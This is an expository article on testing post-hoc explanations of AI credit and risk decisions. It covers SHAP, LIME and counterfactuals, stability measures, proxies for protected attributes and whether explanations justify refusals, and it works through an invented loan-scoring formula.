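# Testing Explanations of AI Decisions for Stability, Proxies for Protected Attributes, and Justification

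## Explanations of AI outputs and what can be asked of them

An explanation of an AI output is an account of why a system produced that output from a particular input. Lenders, employers, insurers and courts use statistical models to score people, and many of these models combine their inputs in too many ways for a person to trace how a score was produced. Anyone who wants to know why a score was low then has to rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account produced after the output by applying a separate method to the model or by asking the model itself.

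Financial firms routinely use methods to explain AI outputs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI employed some explanation method and 64% used one called SHAP. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe fitting whichever model performs best and then explaining it with SHAP or a related method, LIME, as "close to a default" in credit risk management.

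Consider an invented lender that scores each applicant with the formula

f = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 1 × postcode index

The postcode index is a number that the lender assigns to each neighbourhood. All three inputs are scaled so that the average applicant has a value of zero. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0. One applicant has an income of −0.5 (somewhat below average), a debt of 0.4 and a postcode index of −0.8. The score is −1.0 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −2.2, so the lender refuses the loan.

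### Feature attributions

A feature is one item of input, such as income. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a model's output for one case, the user generates many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. The user then fits a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simpler model's weights are the explanation. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

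*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP compares the applicant with a *reference*, which is an input or group of inputs. It switches the features one at a time from their reference values to the applicant's, and attributes each change in the score to the feature that was switched.

The trouble is that the order of switching can matter. Suppose another lender deducts one point only from applicants who have both a low income and a high debt. Switch income first and nothing happens until debt follows, so debt takes the whole point; switch debt first and income takes it. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which here gives half a point to each. In general, if F is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the applicant's values for the features in S are known, the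 SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The loan formula doesn't need this procedure because its terms add up. For a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that each feature's contribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value. With the average applicant as reference, income contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0, debt contributes −1 × 0.4 = −0.4, and the postcode index contributes 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8. These sum to −2.2, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's score of 0. The attribution is therefore *additive* as *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the term, meaning that the contributions sum to the difference between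 the explained output and a reference output. Low income is the first reason for the refusal and postcode the second.

LIME can produce a different list from SHAP. A weighted sum fitted to the loan formula in its original units recovers the weights 2, −1 and 1. Debt and postcode tie for second place by the size of their weights, whereas SHAP gives postcode a value twice the size of debt's. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The weights measure how fast the score would move if an input changed, while the SHAP values measure how far each of the applicant's inputs has moved the score from the average.

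The gap can be wider with complicated models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to explain the same diabetes prediction from a neural network and got four different explanations. The patient's body mass index counted towards diabetes under LIME and against it under SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result does not settle such disagreements, although users of SHAP sometimes assume it does. It shows that, for a given function v, only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. But the choice of v also matters, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. If someone's income is unknown, for example, one could fill the gap with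 incomes from all applicants or only from those who share the known postcode. If people in low-index postcodes also tend to earn less, the second rule shifts some of the effect of income onto postcode. The loan example avoids this problem by assuming that the three features are independent, which is rarely true of real lending data.

### Counterfactuals and written reasons

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. A lender can give such an explanation without disclosing or even understanding how the model works internally, because the explanation concerns only how the output depends on facts about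 the applicant.

A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. The applicant with a score of −2.2 would have reached exactly 0 with an income of 0.6 instead of −0.5, with a debt of −1.8 instead of 0.4, or with both an income of 0.2 and a debt of −0.4. Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to hear about, because some things are easier to change than others, and they suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

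The remaining kind of post-hoc explanation is prose. A language model that judges a loan application can add a sentence such as "I would decline, because the income is low for this level of debt." It is an open question whether such a sentence describes what the model did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the example of two patients who differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, then age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. They tested 18 models by having other models predict each one's answers on similar cases, with and without the written reasons. The reasons closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, but between 5% and 15% of them misled every predictor. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more critical, calling such self-explanations "questionably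 faithful" and arguing that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. A working rule that fits both results is to treat the written reasons as claims and check them against something else, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does with SHAP values.

Lenders can also give one model's attributions to a language model and have it write the letter. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked one of its rationales line by line. The rationale counted the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture against the applicant, though the attributions had scored all three as *lowering* the risk. It also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This single case shows that correct numbers in the prompt do not guarantee correct reasons in the letter, but it cannot show how often such errors occur.

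### Models that need no separate explanation

The loan formula is short enough to read, so an applicant who had it could work out every number above without any explanation method. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, lists two other kinds of readable model: decision trees, which a reader follows from question to question, and additive models, which give each input its own curve and sum the results.

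In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models. Rudin reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases also leaves each individual unsure whether their case is among the other 10%. For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

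On credit data, a readable model did much worse than a complex one. Pratama and Tseng used a public set of 32,581 loan applications to compare a logistic regression (a readable weighted sum, much like the loan formula) with a stack of complex models. Among 6,517 test cases, the logistic regression wrongly declined 570 applicants who in fact repaid, while the complex system declined 40. The logistic regression also missed more defaults, 473 against 364. Most of its additional errors were therefore wrongful declines, which harm applicants. But the comparison included no small decision tree or additive model with curves, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have been lost with a better readable model.

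### Stability, protected attributes and justification

Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. The refused applicant has reason to ask three questions before relying on an explanation for any of these purposes. The loan example makes these questions unusually easy to tell apart because its attributions are exact, so none of the difficulties below comes from an explanation that misdescribes the arithmetic.

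*Would the explanation stay the same under changes that should not matter?* For this applicant it would. If the lender records the income as −0.49 instead of −0.50, the contribution of income goes from −1.00 to −0.98 and the order of the reasons does not change. Running the calculation again gives the same numbers. (Complex models are less obliging, and measuring how much an explanation moves first requires a decision about which changes are small enough to ignore.)

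*Does the explanation expose or conceal a protected attribute?* A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age, on which the law forbids lenders to base certain decisions. Ethnicity is not an input to the formula, so it has no SHAP value, but postcode has one of −0.8. If the postcode index differs on average between two ethnic groups, that value gives a reader who knows the area a clue to the applicant's group, while other readers see only an effect of location.

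A counterfactual explanation leaves out more. "You would have received the loan with an income of 0.6" is true, but it doesn't show that an applicant with the same debt and an average postcode would have needed only 0.2. Whether postcode is therefore a *proxy* (a stand-in) for ethnicity depends on how one defines "proxy".

Whether an explanation mentions a protected attribute does not settle whether the model used it. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. Someone who approximates that model with a simpler one could conclude that it predicts rearrest because a person is black. That rule might reproduce the model's predictions quite accurately, even though race was never an input. Rawal and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which a model relies on a protected attribute but its developer has built it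 so that standard explanation methods fail to reveal this.

*Does the explanation show that the refusal was right?* Suppose a clerk mistyped the income, and the true figure is 0.7. The correct score is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the lender should have approved the loan. The SHAP values for the recorded application stay the same, and they accurately explain a refusal that the lender's own rule does not support. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries on COMPAS forms are wrong, more than half of the forms contain at least one error, because each has more than 130 entries.

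Even with clean data, the attributions only apply the weights. They do not explain why income should count double, or why a neighbourhood should count against a person at all. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that a lender who expects a challenge has little incentive to supply an explanation that would help the challenge succeed. Their point is part of a wider dispute over whether post-hoc explanations can justify decisions.

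The mistyped application combines a stable explanation with an unjustified refusal, and the applicant can learn nothing about the role of ethnicity from that stability. Other combinations are as easy to construct. A second lender could drop the postcode and score applicants by 2 × income − debt, where incomes and debts are distributed the same way in both ethnic groups. With the original income of −0.5, the applicant would score −1.4, and no one could infer the applicant's ethnic group from any attribution.

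But suppose this lender uses a few past applicants as its reference and draws new ones each time. If one sample matches the average, income contributes −1.0 and debt −0.4. If the next sample has an average income of −0.4 and an average debt of −0.3, income contributes 2 × (−0.5 + 0.4) = −0.2 and debt contributes −(0.4 + 0.3) = −0.7. The main reason for the refusal has switched from income to debt, though the applicant and the formula are the same.

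The refusal might still be proper. If the applicant had concealed a recent bankruptcy that would have led any careful lender to refuse, refusing was the right decision under either list of reasons. It would also have been right at the first lender, but the applicant would still not know what role the postcode played in the formula.

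## Stability when the input changes slightly

Recording the refused applicant's income as −0.49 instead of −0.50 barely moved the SHAP values. Stability tests make the same comparison systematically. The tester keeps the model and the explanation method fixed, alters the input a little, and measures how far the explanation moves. (Usage varies: Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, note that the literature is inconsistent about "robustness" and "stability", and they keep "robustness" for tests in which the model stays fixed.)

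Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons for wanting stable explanations. First, an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly constant for similar inputs. Second, people use explanations to predict what the model would do with slightly different inputs. An applicant who learns that low income was the main reason for a refusal will probably assume that it would still be the main reason at a slightly higher income.

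### The measures

Write x for the input, x′ for a neighbouring input, and e(x) for the list of attributions at x. The double bars below measure the size of a difference, usually as the square root of the sum of squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *local Lipschitz estimate* is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

One measure of stability is the largest ratio of how far the explanation moves to how far the input moves, among all neighbours within a distance ε of the input. A value of 2 means the explanation moves at most twice as far as the input. A second version uses only real cases from the dataset as neighbours. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this version for the COMPAS data, where most small changes make no sense because the variables are categorical.

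Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their *maximum sensitivity* is the furthest that the explanation moves within a radius r:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

It can never exceed r times the worst ratio within that radius. Its advantage is that it stays finite wherever the attributions do, whereas the ratio can grow without limit if the explanation jumps. (An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of 0, so a low value is no evidence of accuracy.)

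Both measures depend on the scale of the attributions, which makes it hard to compare methods that produce numbers of very different sizes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use proportional changes. Their *relative input stability* is

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

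The divisions inside the bars apply to each feature separately, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. *Relative representation stability* keeps the numerator but replaces the inputs in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. *Relative output stability* instead divides by the absolute difference in the model's raw score. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

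Agarwal and colleagues also count a neighbour only if the model gives it the same decision as the original input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola intend the changes to be too small to affect the prediction much, but their formula doesn't require this.

### Running a test

The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues follow a procedure that most later tests share:

1. Choose neighbours. They made 50 altered copies of each case by adding random noise with a spread setting of 0.05. For yes/no features they used random draws, set so that few copies would change.
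2. Discard every copy for which the model's predicted class differs from the original.
3. Explain the original and each remaining copy with the same method and settings. (LIME and SHAP usually involve random sampling, so the result also includes some variation between reruns unless the tester fixes the random seed.)
4. Compute the ratio for each copy and keep the largest. Some testers take the average instead.

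The stability test covered 100 cases from each of three datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS, and Adult, which records people's incomes and occupations. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%.

The largest ratio among 50 copies is only a lower limit on the true maximum, because random sampling can miss the worst neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead ran a search that used the ratios found so far to choose each new neighbour. They allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow to compute. LIME and SHAP were still less stable than methods based on the model's slope. The smaller search can't explain this, because searching less can only make a method look more stable.

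### Two neighbouring applicants

Suppose a second applicant matches the first except for an income of −0.35 instead of −0.5. Income now contributes −0.7 instead of −1.0, and the other two contributions stay the same. The score is −0.7 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −1.9, so the lender refuses this loan too. The measures give these results for the pair.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate | 0.3 ÷ 0.15 | 2 |
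| Distance in maximum sensitivity | 1.0 − 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ratio in relative input stability | 30% ÷ 30% | 1 |
| Ratio in relative output stability | 30% ÷ 0.3 | 1 |
| First reason for the refusal | income, then postcode | changed |

This explanation is very smooth by both measures. The Lipschitz ratio cannot exceed 2 for any neighbour of any applicant, because each contribution is a weight times an input and the largest weight is 2. Relative input stability is exactly 1 for every pair of applicants for whom it is defined, because each contribution changes by the same percentage as its input.

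Yet the main reason for the refusal is income for the first applicant and postcode for the second. Income contributes −1.0 for the first and −0.7 for the second, while postcode contributes −0.8 for both. The two reasons switch order at an income value of −0.4. A lender that tells each applicant only the main reason would send the two applicants different letters, and both letters would be accurate.

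The flip comes from turning numbers into a ranked list, which keeps their order and throws away their sizes. Wherever two contributions are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse them, however smooth the attributions are. So if applicants will see a list, the tester has to compare lists. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use two measures that do this. One counts how many of the top k features the two explanations share, and the other is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The two applicants share none of their top one feature but both of their top two, and the rank correlation is 0.5. (For repeated runs of one method on one case, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, calculate how far down the list the order can be trusted.)

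*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a more general counterpart to the bound of 2. If a model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, its SHAP values change by at most L times a constant that depends on the number of features, again per unit of change in the input.

This guarantee holds if SHAP fills in missing features from a fixed reference or from all applicants. If it fills them in from applicants who share the known features, L + 2BM replaces L. B is the output's largest possible absolute value, and M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the known ones change. M is zero when features are independent, as in the loan example, and can be large when one feature is nearly a combination of the others. The guarantee doesn't cover decision trees, because their output jumps at every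 split.

### Early findings with images

Much of the worry about unstable explanations began with image classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for image changes too small for a person to see that kept the network's label the same but changed the attributions as much as possible. They found such changes for several widely used attribution methods, and the highlighted region could shift from the object to an irrelevant part of the picture. Similarly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a network that gave a dog's breed a probability of 0.7308 in one image and 0.7307 in a nearly identical one, even though the attributions were very different.

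According to Ghorbani and colleagues' account, the network also contributes to such results, which are often read as showing that the explanation methods are unreliable. The boundary between two classes is made up of many almost flat pieces, and near where two pieces meet, a tiny change to the input can alter which features the output responds to. A method that reports those features accurately would have to change its explanation there.

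### When the explanation ought to change

The same thing can happen with a lending rule that anyone can read. Suppose the lender adds a penalty of one point for any debt above 0.41. The first applicant's debt is 0.40, so their explanation doesn't change. An otherwise identical applicant with a debt of 0.42 pays the penalty, so debt contributes −1.42 instead of −0.40. The explanation changes by 1.02 when the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 51. The lender refuses both applicants, so discarding neighbours with a different decision doesn't remove this pair.

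This explanation is very unstable by the Lipschitz measure, but it is correct, because debt is the main reason for the second refusal and the least important reason for the first. A method that gave both applicants similar attributions would score better on stability but misinform at least one of them.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to stability tests in general because a changed attribution may mean that the model's reasoning has changed. They consider an unchanged prediction very weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. With only two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time.

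A slight change to the input can change a model's reasoning without changing its prediction. To show this, researchers built a two-stage model that judges whether film reviews are positive. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second sees only those words, so the researchers could observe the model's reasoning without relying on an attribution method. They replaced some words in each review with near-synonyms, looking for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With 10% of the words replaced, they found a version with no overlap between the old and new selections for 31.8% of reviews. With 20% replaced, they found one for 50.5%.

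For those reviews, the model based the same verdict on entirely different words, so a faithful explanation would also have had to change. Because the search looked for the worst case, the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary rewording has this effect. But they do undermine the inference that an explanation method is bad if its explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, especially since the attacks on explanation methods rely on the same kind of search.

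The problem is harder for explanations meant to help someone get a better outcome. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if, whenever the person could make a change that would help enough, it points towards such a change. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring the benefit there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous.

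A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender's score contains the term x², where x is the requested loan minus the mid-sized amount that the lender likes least. An applicant slightly below that amount does best to ask for less, and one slightly above it does best to ask for more, so a useful attribution is negative below that amount and positive above it. If the attribution changes continuously, it must pass through zero. But an attribution of zero implies that changing the loan size won't help, when a change in either direction would.

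The same difficulty affects counterfactual explanations, because the nearest successful application can switch from one side to the other. Only a few applicants sit exactly on the switching point, but everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets the opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up continuity than useful advice. They also suggest avoiding the conflict by reporting every direction that would help, because a set of options can change gradually where a single recommendation has to jump. The theorem does not apply to the original loan formula when the goal is approval. The formula's approved applications form a region without dents, so each refused applicant has exactly one nearest approved point, and that point moves smoothly as the application changes.

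### Restricting the neighbourhood

Defenders of stability tests can accept that explanations should follow the model and compare only inputs that the model treats alike. Ju and colleagues themselves suggest testing on models trained to resist small alterations and leaving out cases where the model has low confidence. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the explanation by the change inside the network or in its output.

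Dividing by the change in output works well for the lender with the debt penalty, because the explanation doesn't get a worse result for reporting a real jump in the score. Moving from a debt of 0.40 to 0.42 changes the debt contribution by 255% and the score by 1.02, so relative output stability is 2.55 ÷ 1.02 = 2.5. Without the penalty, the contribution changes by 5% and the score by 0.02, which also gives 2.5.

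A December 2025 proposal builds the output into the definition of a neighbour. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two inputs as similar if they lie within a distance ρ of each other and the model's raw scores for the predicted class differ by at most δ. Their measure, *output similarity-based robustness*, is the average distance between the original attributions and those of similar inputs:

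$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,\bigl[\|e(x)-e(\tilde{x})\|\bigr], \qquad |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \quad \|x-\tilde{x}\| \le \rho$$

Here F_y is the raw score for the predicted class y, and lower values mean greater stability. The method finds similar inputs by training a generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network produces new images, and another is trained to distinguish them from the original. Extra terms in the training objective favour new images that keep the predicted class and a score within the permitted range. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

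Kiourti and colleagues tested explanation methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one good model and one poor one. On the digits, for example, the two models had accuracies of 99.1% and 69.0%. A conventional sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently depending on the model. It put Integrated Gradients last on the good photograph model and fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it assesses the method rather than the model.

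That conclusion needs some caution. The measure uses absolute distances, so a method that produces larger numbers will tend to look less stable on any model, which could help keep the ranking constant. The conventional measure also uses absolute distances, but its ranking did change, so scale is unlikely to be the full explanation. The large δ, chosen to capture as many similar images as possible, is another reason for caution. The published examples use a δ of 5. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148, so "similar output" is a loose requirement at that setting.

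Tightening δ wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because nearby inputs can get the same output for different reasons, and an accurate explanation has to reflect that. Under the original loan formula, a neighbour with an income of −0.4, a debt of 0.4 and a postcode index of −1.0 scores −0.8 − 0.4 − 1.0 = −2.2, the same as the first applicant. But postcode is now the main reason, because a slightly higher income has cancelled out a slightly worse postcode. This neighbour counts as similar under any δ. The pair does even worse on relative output stability, because the difference in scores is zero and the result is therefore as large as the choice of ε_min allows.

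### Distance and radius

All of these stability scores depend on what the tester counts as near. Suppose the lender records income in units a tenth of the size, so that −0.5 becomes −5, and reduces the weight on income from 2 to 0.2. Every applicant's score and SHAP values stay the same, but the gap between the first two applicants grows from 0.15 to 1.5, and their ratio drops from 2 to 0.2. The worst ratio for any pair falls to 1, which is the weight on debt and on postcode. Measuring changes as percentages avoids this dependence on units, but the percentage change in debt is undefined for an applicant with exactly average debt, whose recorded value is 0.

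The radius matters at least as much, and it affects the measures differently. For the original loan formula, the worst Lipschitz ratio is 2 at any radius, while the maximum sensitivity is twice the radius. The first reason can't change within a radius of 0.08 but can within 0.1, because raising income by a little over 0.08 and lowering the postcode index by a little over 0.04 puts postcode first. With the debt penalty, the worst Lipschitz ratio is 2 for any radius below 0.01 and rises to about 101 just beyond it.

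The result also changes if we take the average ratio instead of the maximum. Under the original formula, the average is about 1.4 when an applicant's neighbours lie in random directions. The average describes a typical neighbour, but it can hide a threshold that only a few of the sampled neighbours cross.

With complex models, a slightly larger radius can also change which neighbours remain after the second step of the procedure. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With another type of noise, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept their label. A stability score based on so few copies describes an unusual group of neighbours.

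Some explanation methods average over a radius of their own around the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that attributions from SmoothGrad, and from a variant of LIME, change by at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ for each unit of change in the input, where σ is the width of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, so anyone can get a better stability score by averaging over a wider area. Moderate smoothing also made attributions more accurate in the image experiments of Yeh and colleagues. But near a steep step in the model, smoothing spreads the effect of the step over people on both sides, and an applicant just short of a threshold may not learn that the threshold exists.

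Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no value of their estimate is ideal for every purpose, and they use it only to compare methods under the same settings. They add that someone debugging a model may want every influence on the output, including erratic ones, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist.

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) develops this distinction and gives a reason for choosing one radius over another. Records have finite precision, so an explanation meant to reveal a pattern in the world should stay the same when the input changes by no more than the likely error in the data. If the lender knows incomes only to within 0.15, it cannot distinguish the first two applicants, so it has no good basis for telling either of them that income mattered more than postcode. It could still truthfully name income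 and postcode as the two largest reasons, since debt comes third for both applicants.

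## Stability when the model is retrained or the method is rerun

Even if every figure about the refused applicant were exact, the explanation could change if someone compared the applicant with a different reference, used a different explanation method, reran a method that uses random sampling, or retrained the model. Whoever produces the explanation chooses the reference and the method, but sampling and retraining leave part of the result to chance.

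### Another reference

The SHAP values of −1.0 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.8 for postcode compare the applicant with the average applicant. But the applicant may want to know why somebody else got a loan. Suppose this other person has an income of −0.2, a debt of 0 and a postcode index of 1.2, which gives a score of −0.4 − 0 + 1.2 = 0.8. The SHAP values with this person as the reference are as follows.

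| Feature | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (−0.5 + 0.2) | −0.6 |
| Debt | −1 × (0.4 − 0) | −0.4 |
| Postcode index | 1 × (−0.8 − 1.2) | −2.0 |

They sum to −3.0, the difference between the scores of −2.2 and 0.8. Postcode has replaced income as the first reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Both lists are accurate. One explains why the applicant scored below average, and the other explains why the applicant scored below a particular successful person from a much better-rated neighbourhood. This isn't a case of two nearly equal contributions swapping places, because postcode now counts more than three times as much as income. More data or computing time would not bring the lists together either. The lender has to state the reference along with the explanation, since "postcode was the main reason" has no definite meaning without it. (With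 an approved applicant from the same neighbourhood as the reference, postcode would get a value of exactly zero, which is convenient for a lender that would rather not mention it.)

### Another method

LIME and SHAP already disagree about the loan formula. Krishna and colleagues (2022) call such disagreement between methods the "disagreement problem". In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) distinguish it from the problem they study, in which a single method can give different explanations for equally good models.

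Running LIME and SHAP for longer would not make them agree, because LIME reports weights and SHAP reports contributions. For the same reason, averaging their results is meaningless. Income has a weight of 2 and a contribution of −1.0, and their average of 0.5 is neither a weight nor a contribution. The lender needs to decide what the explanation should tell people and then stick to a method that provides it.

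### Rerunning the same method

Exact SHAP values depend on the model's output for every subset of features. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so 79 features have about 6 × 10²³. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree models, but general-purpose programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a random sample of subsets. They also fill in missing features from a limited sample of cases, the *background dataset*, which serves as the reference. Drawing a new background dataset for each run therefore changes the reference at random.

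The effect can be large even for the loan formula. Suppose the lender uses 100 randomly drawn past applicants as the reference, and that incomes and postcode indices vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sample's average income is typically off by about 0.1, which moves the contribution of income by 0.2, the entire gap between income and postcode. About one run in five will put postcode first, compared with about one in 400 if the lender uses 1,000 past applicants.

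Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call it *explanation multiplicity* when the same decision has several valid but substantively different explanations. In their example, a neural network rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP listed savings, employment history and credit duration as the top three factors, while another run on the same model listed the checking account, existing credit lines and credit history.

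To find the source of such differences, they gave every run two random seeds, one for training and selecting the model and the other for the sampling in the explanation. They could vary either seed while holding the other fixed. They used six types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on three datasets: 392 diabetes cases, 988 German credit applicants and the incomes of 45,960 people in Virginia. The background dataset contained 50 cases for diabetes and 100 for the others.

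Most of the disagreement came from retraining on the two small datasets and from the explainer on the large one. Hwang and colleagues reason that a large training set produces much the same model each time, while the explanation is still based on only 100 people. They add that 100 people represent a large, complex population poorly. This second point is less convincing, because the income data had only eight features (half as many as the German credit data) and the error of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population. It seems more likely that the explainer's noise was present on all three datasets and was more noticeable on the large one because retraining changed the model less.

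The amount of disagreement they found depended on the measure. Suppose one run gives five features the values 0.200, 0.052, 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049, and the next gives them 0.200, 0.049, 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052. The distance between the two lists, calculated as in the previous section, is only about 0.004, but two of the top three features have changed. The *Jaccard distance* measures this change by dividing the number of features in both top-three sets by the number in either, then subtracting the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

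The German credit data had one dominant feature followed by several of almost equal importance. The problem was worse for the income data, because the most important features themselves moved a lot. Explanations generally looked much more stable when measured by the distance between attributions than by the top-three comparison.

To judge whether a given amount of disagreement is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with randomised baselines. For distances, they took a fixed total T of attribution and scattered it at random over the features, with feature i receiving a share mᵢ on average. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

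$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)$$

where a higher κ means less scatter. In their central setting, T is 0.4, κ is 10, and the top three features receive 70% of the total on average, split evenly, while the others split the rest. With eight features, the expected squared distance is then about 0.024, which means a typical distance of 0.15. For rankings, they started from one shared order and disturbed it twice. Each pair of features that is out of order multiplies a ranking's probability by q, so a lower q keeps rankings closer to the shared order.

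Real explanations often disagreed on the top three features almost as much as the rankings in this second baseline did. The baseline rankings share an underlying order, so they disagree less than random selections would, and the similarity doesn't mean that SHAP was picking features at random. Two sets of three features drawn at random from eight have an average Jaccard distance of 0.74. Hwang and colleagues also centred q on 0.4 because that value matched the variability they had observed, so part of the resemblance comes from that choice. The comparison between measures is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the baselines.

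With the model fixed, SHAP values changed less for confident predictions (probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for borderline ones. But the values were also smaller for confident predictions, so small changes could still reorder the features.

### How much of the ranking survives a rerun

A lender that has run SHAP 50 times on one applicant has 50 values for each feature. The separability measure of Conti and colleagues uses these to estimate a distribution for each feature and then calculates how far two distributions p and q overlap:

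$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top features among which every pair reaches a chosen threshold, which is 0.9 in the paper. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach 0.9.

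For the loan formula with 100 past applicants as the reference, the distance between income and postcode is about 0.7, so even which feature ranks first is unreliable. With 1,000, the distance is about 0.98, and the lender can trust the ranking.

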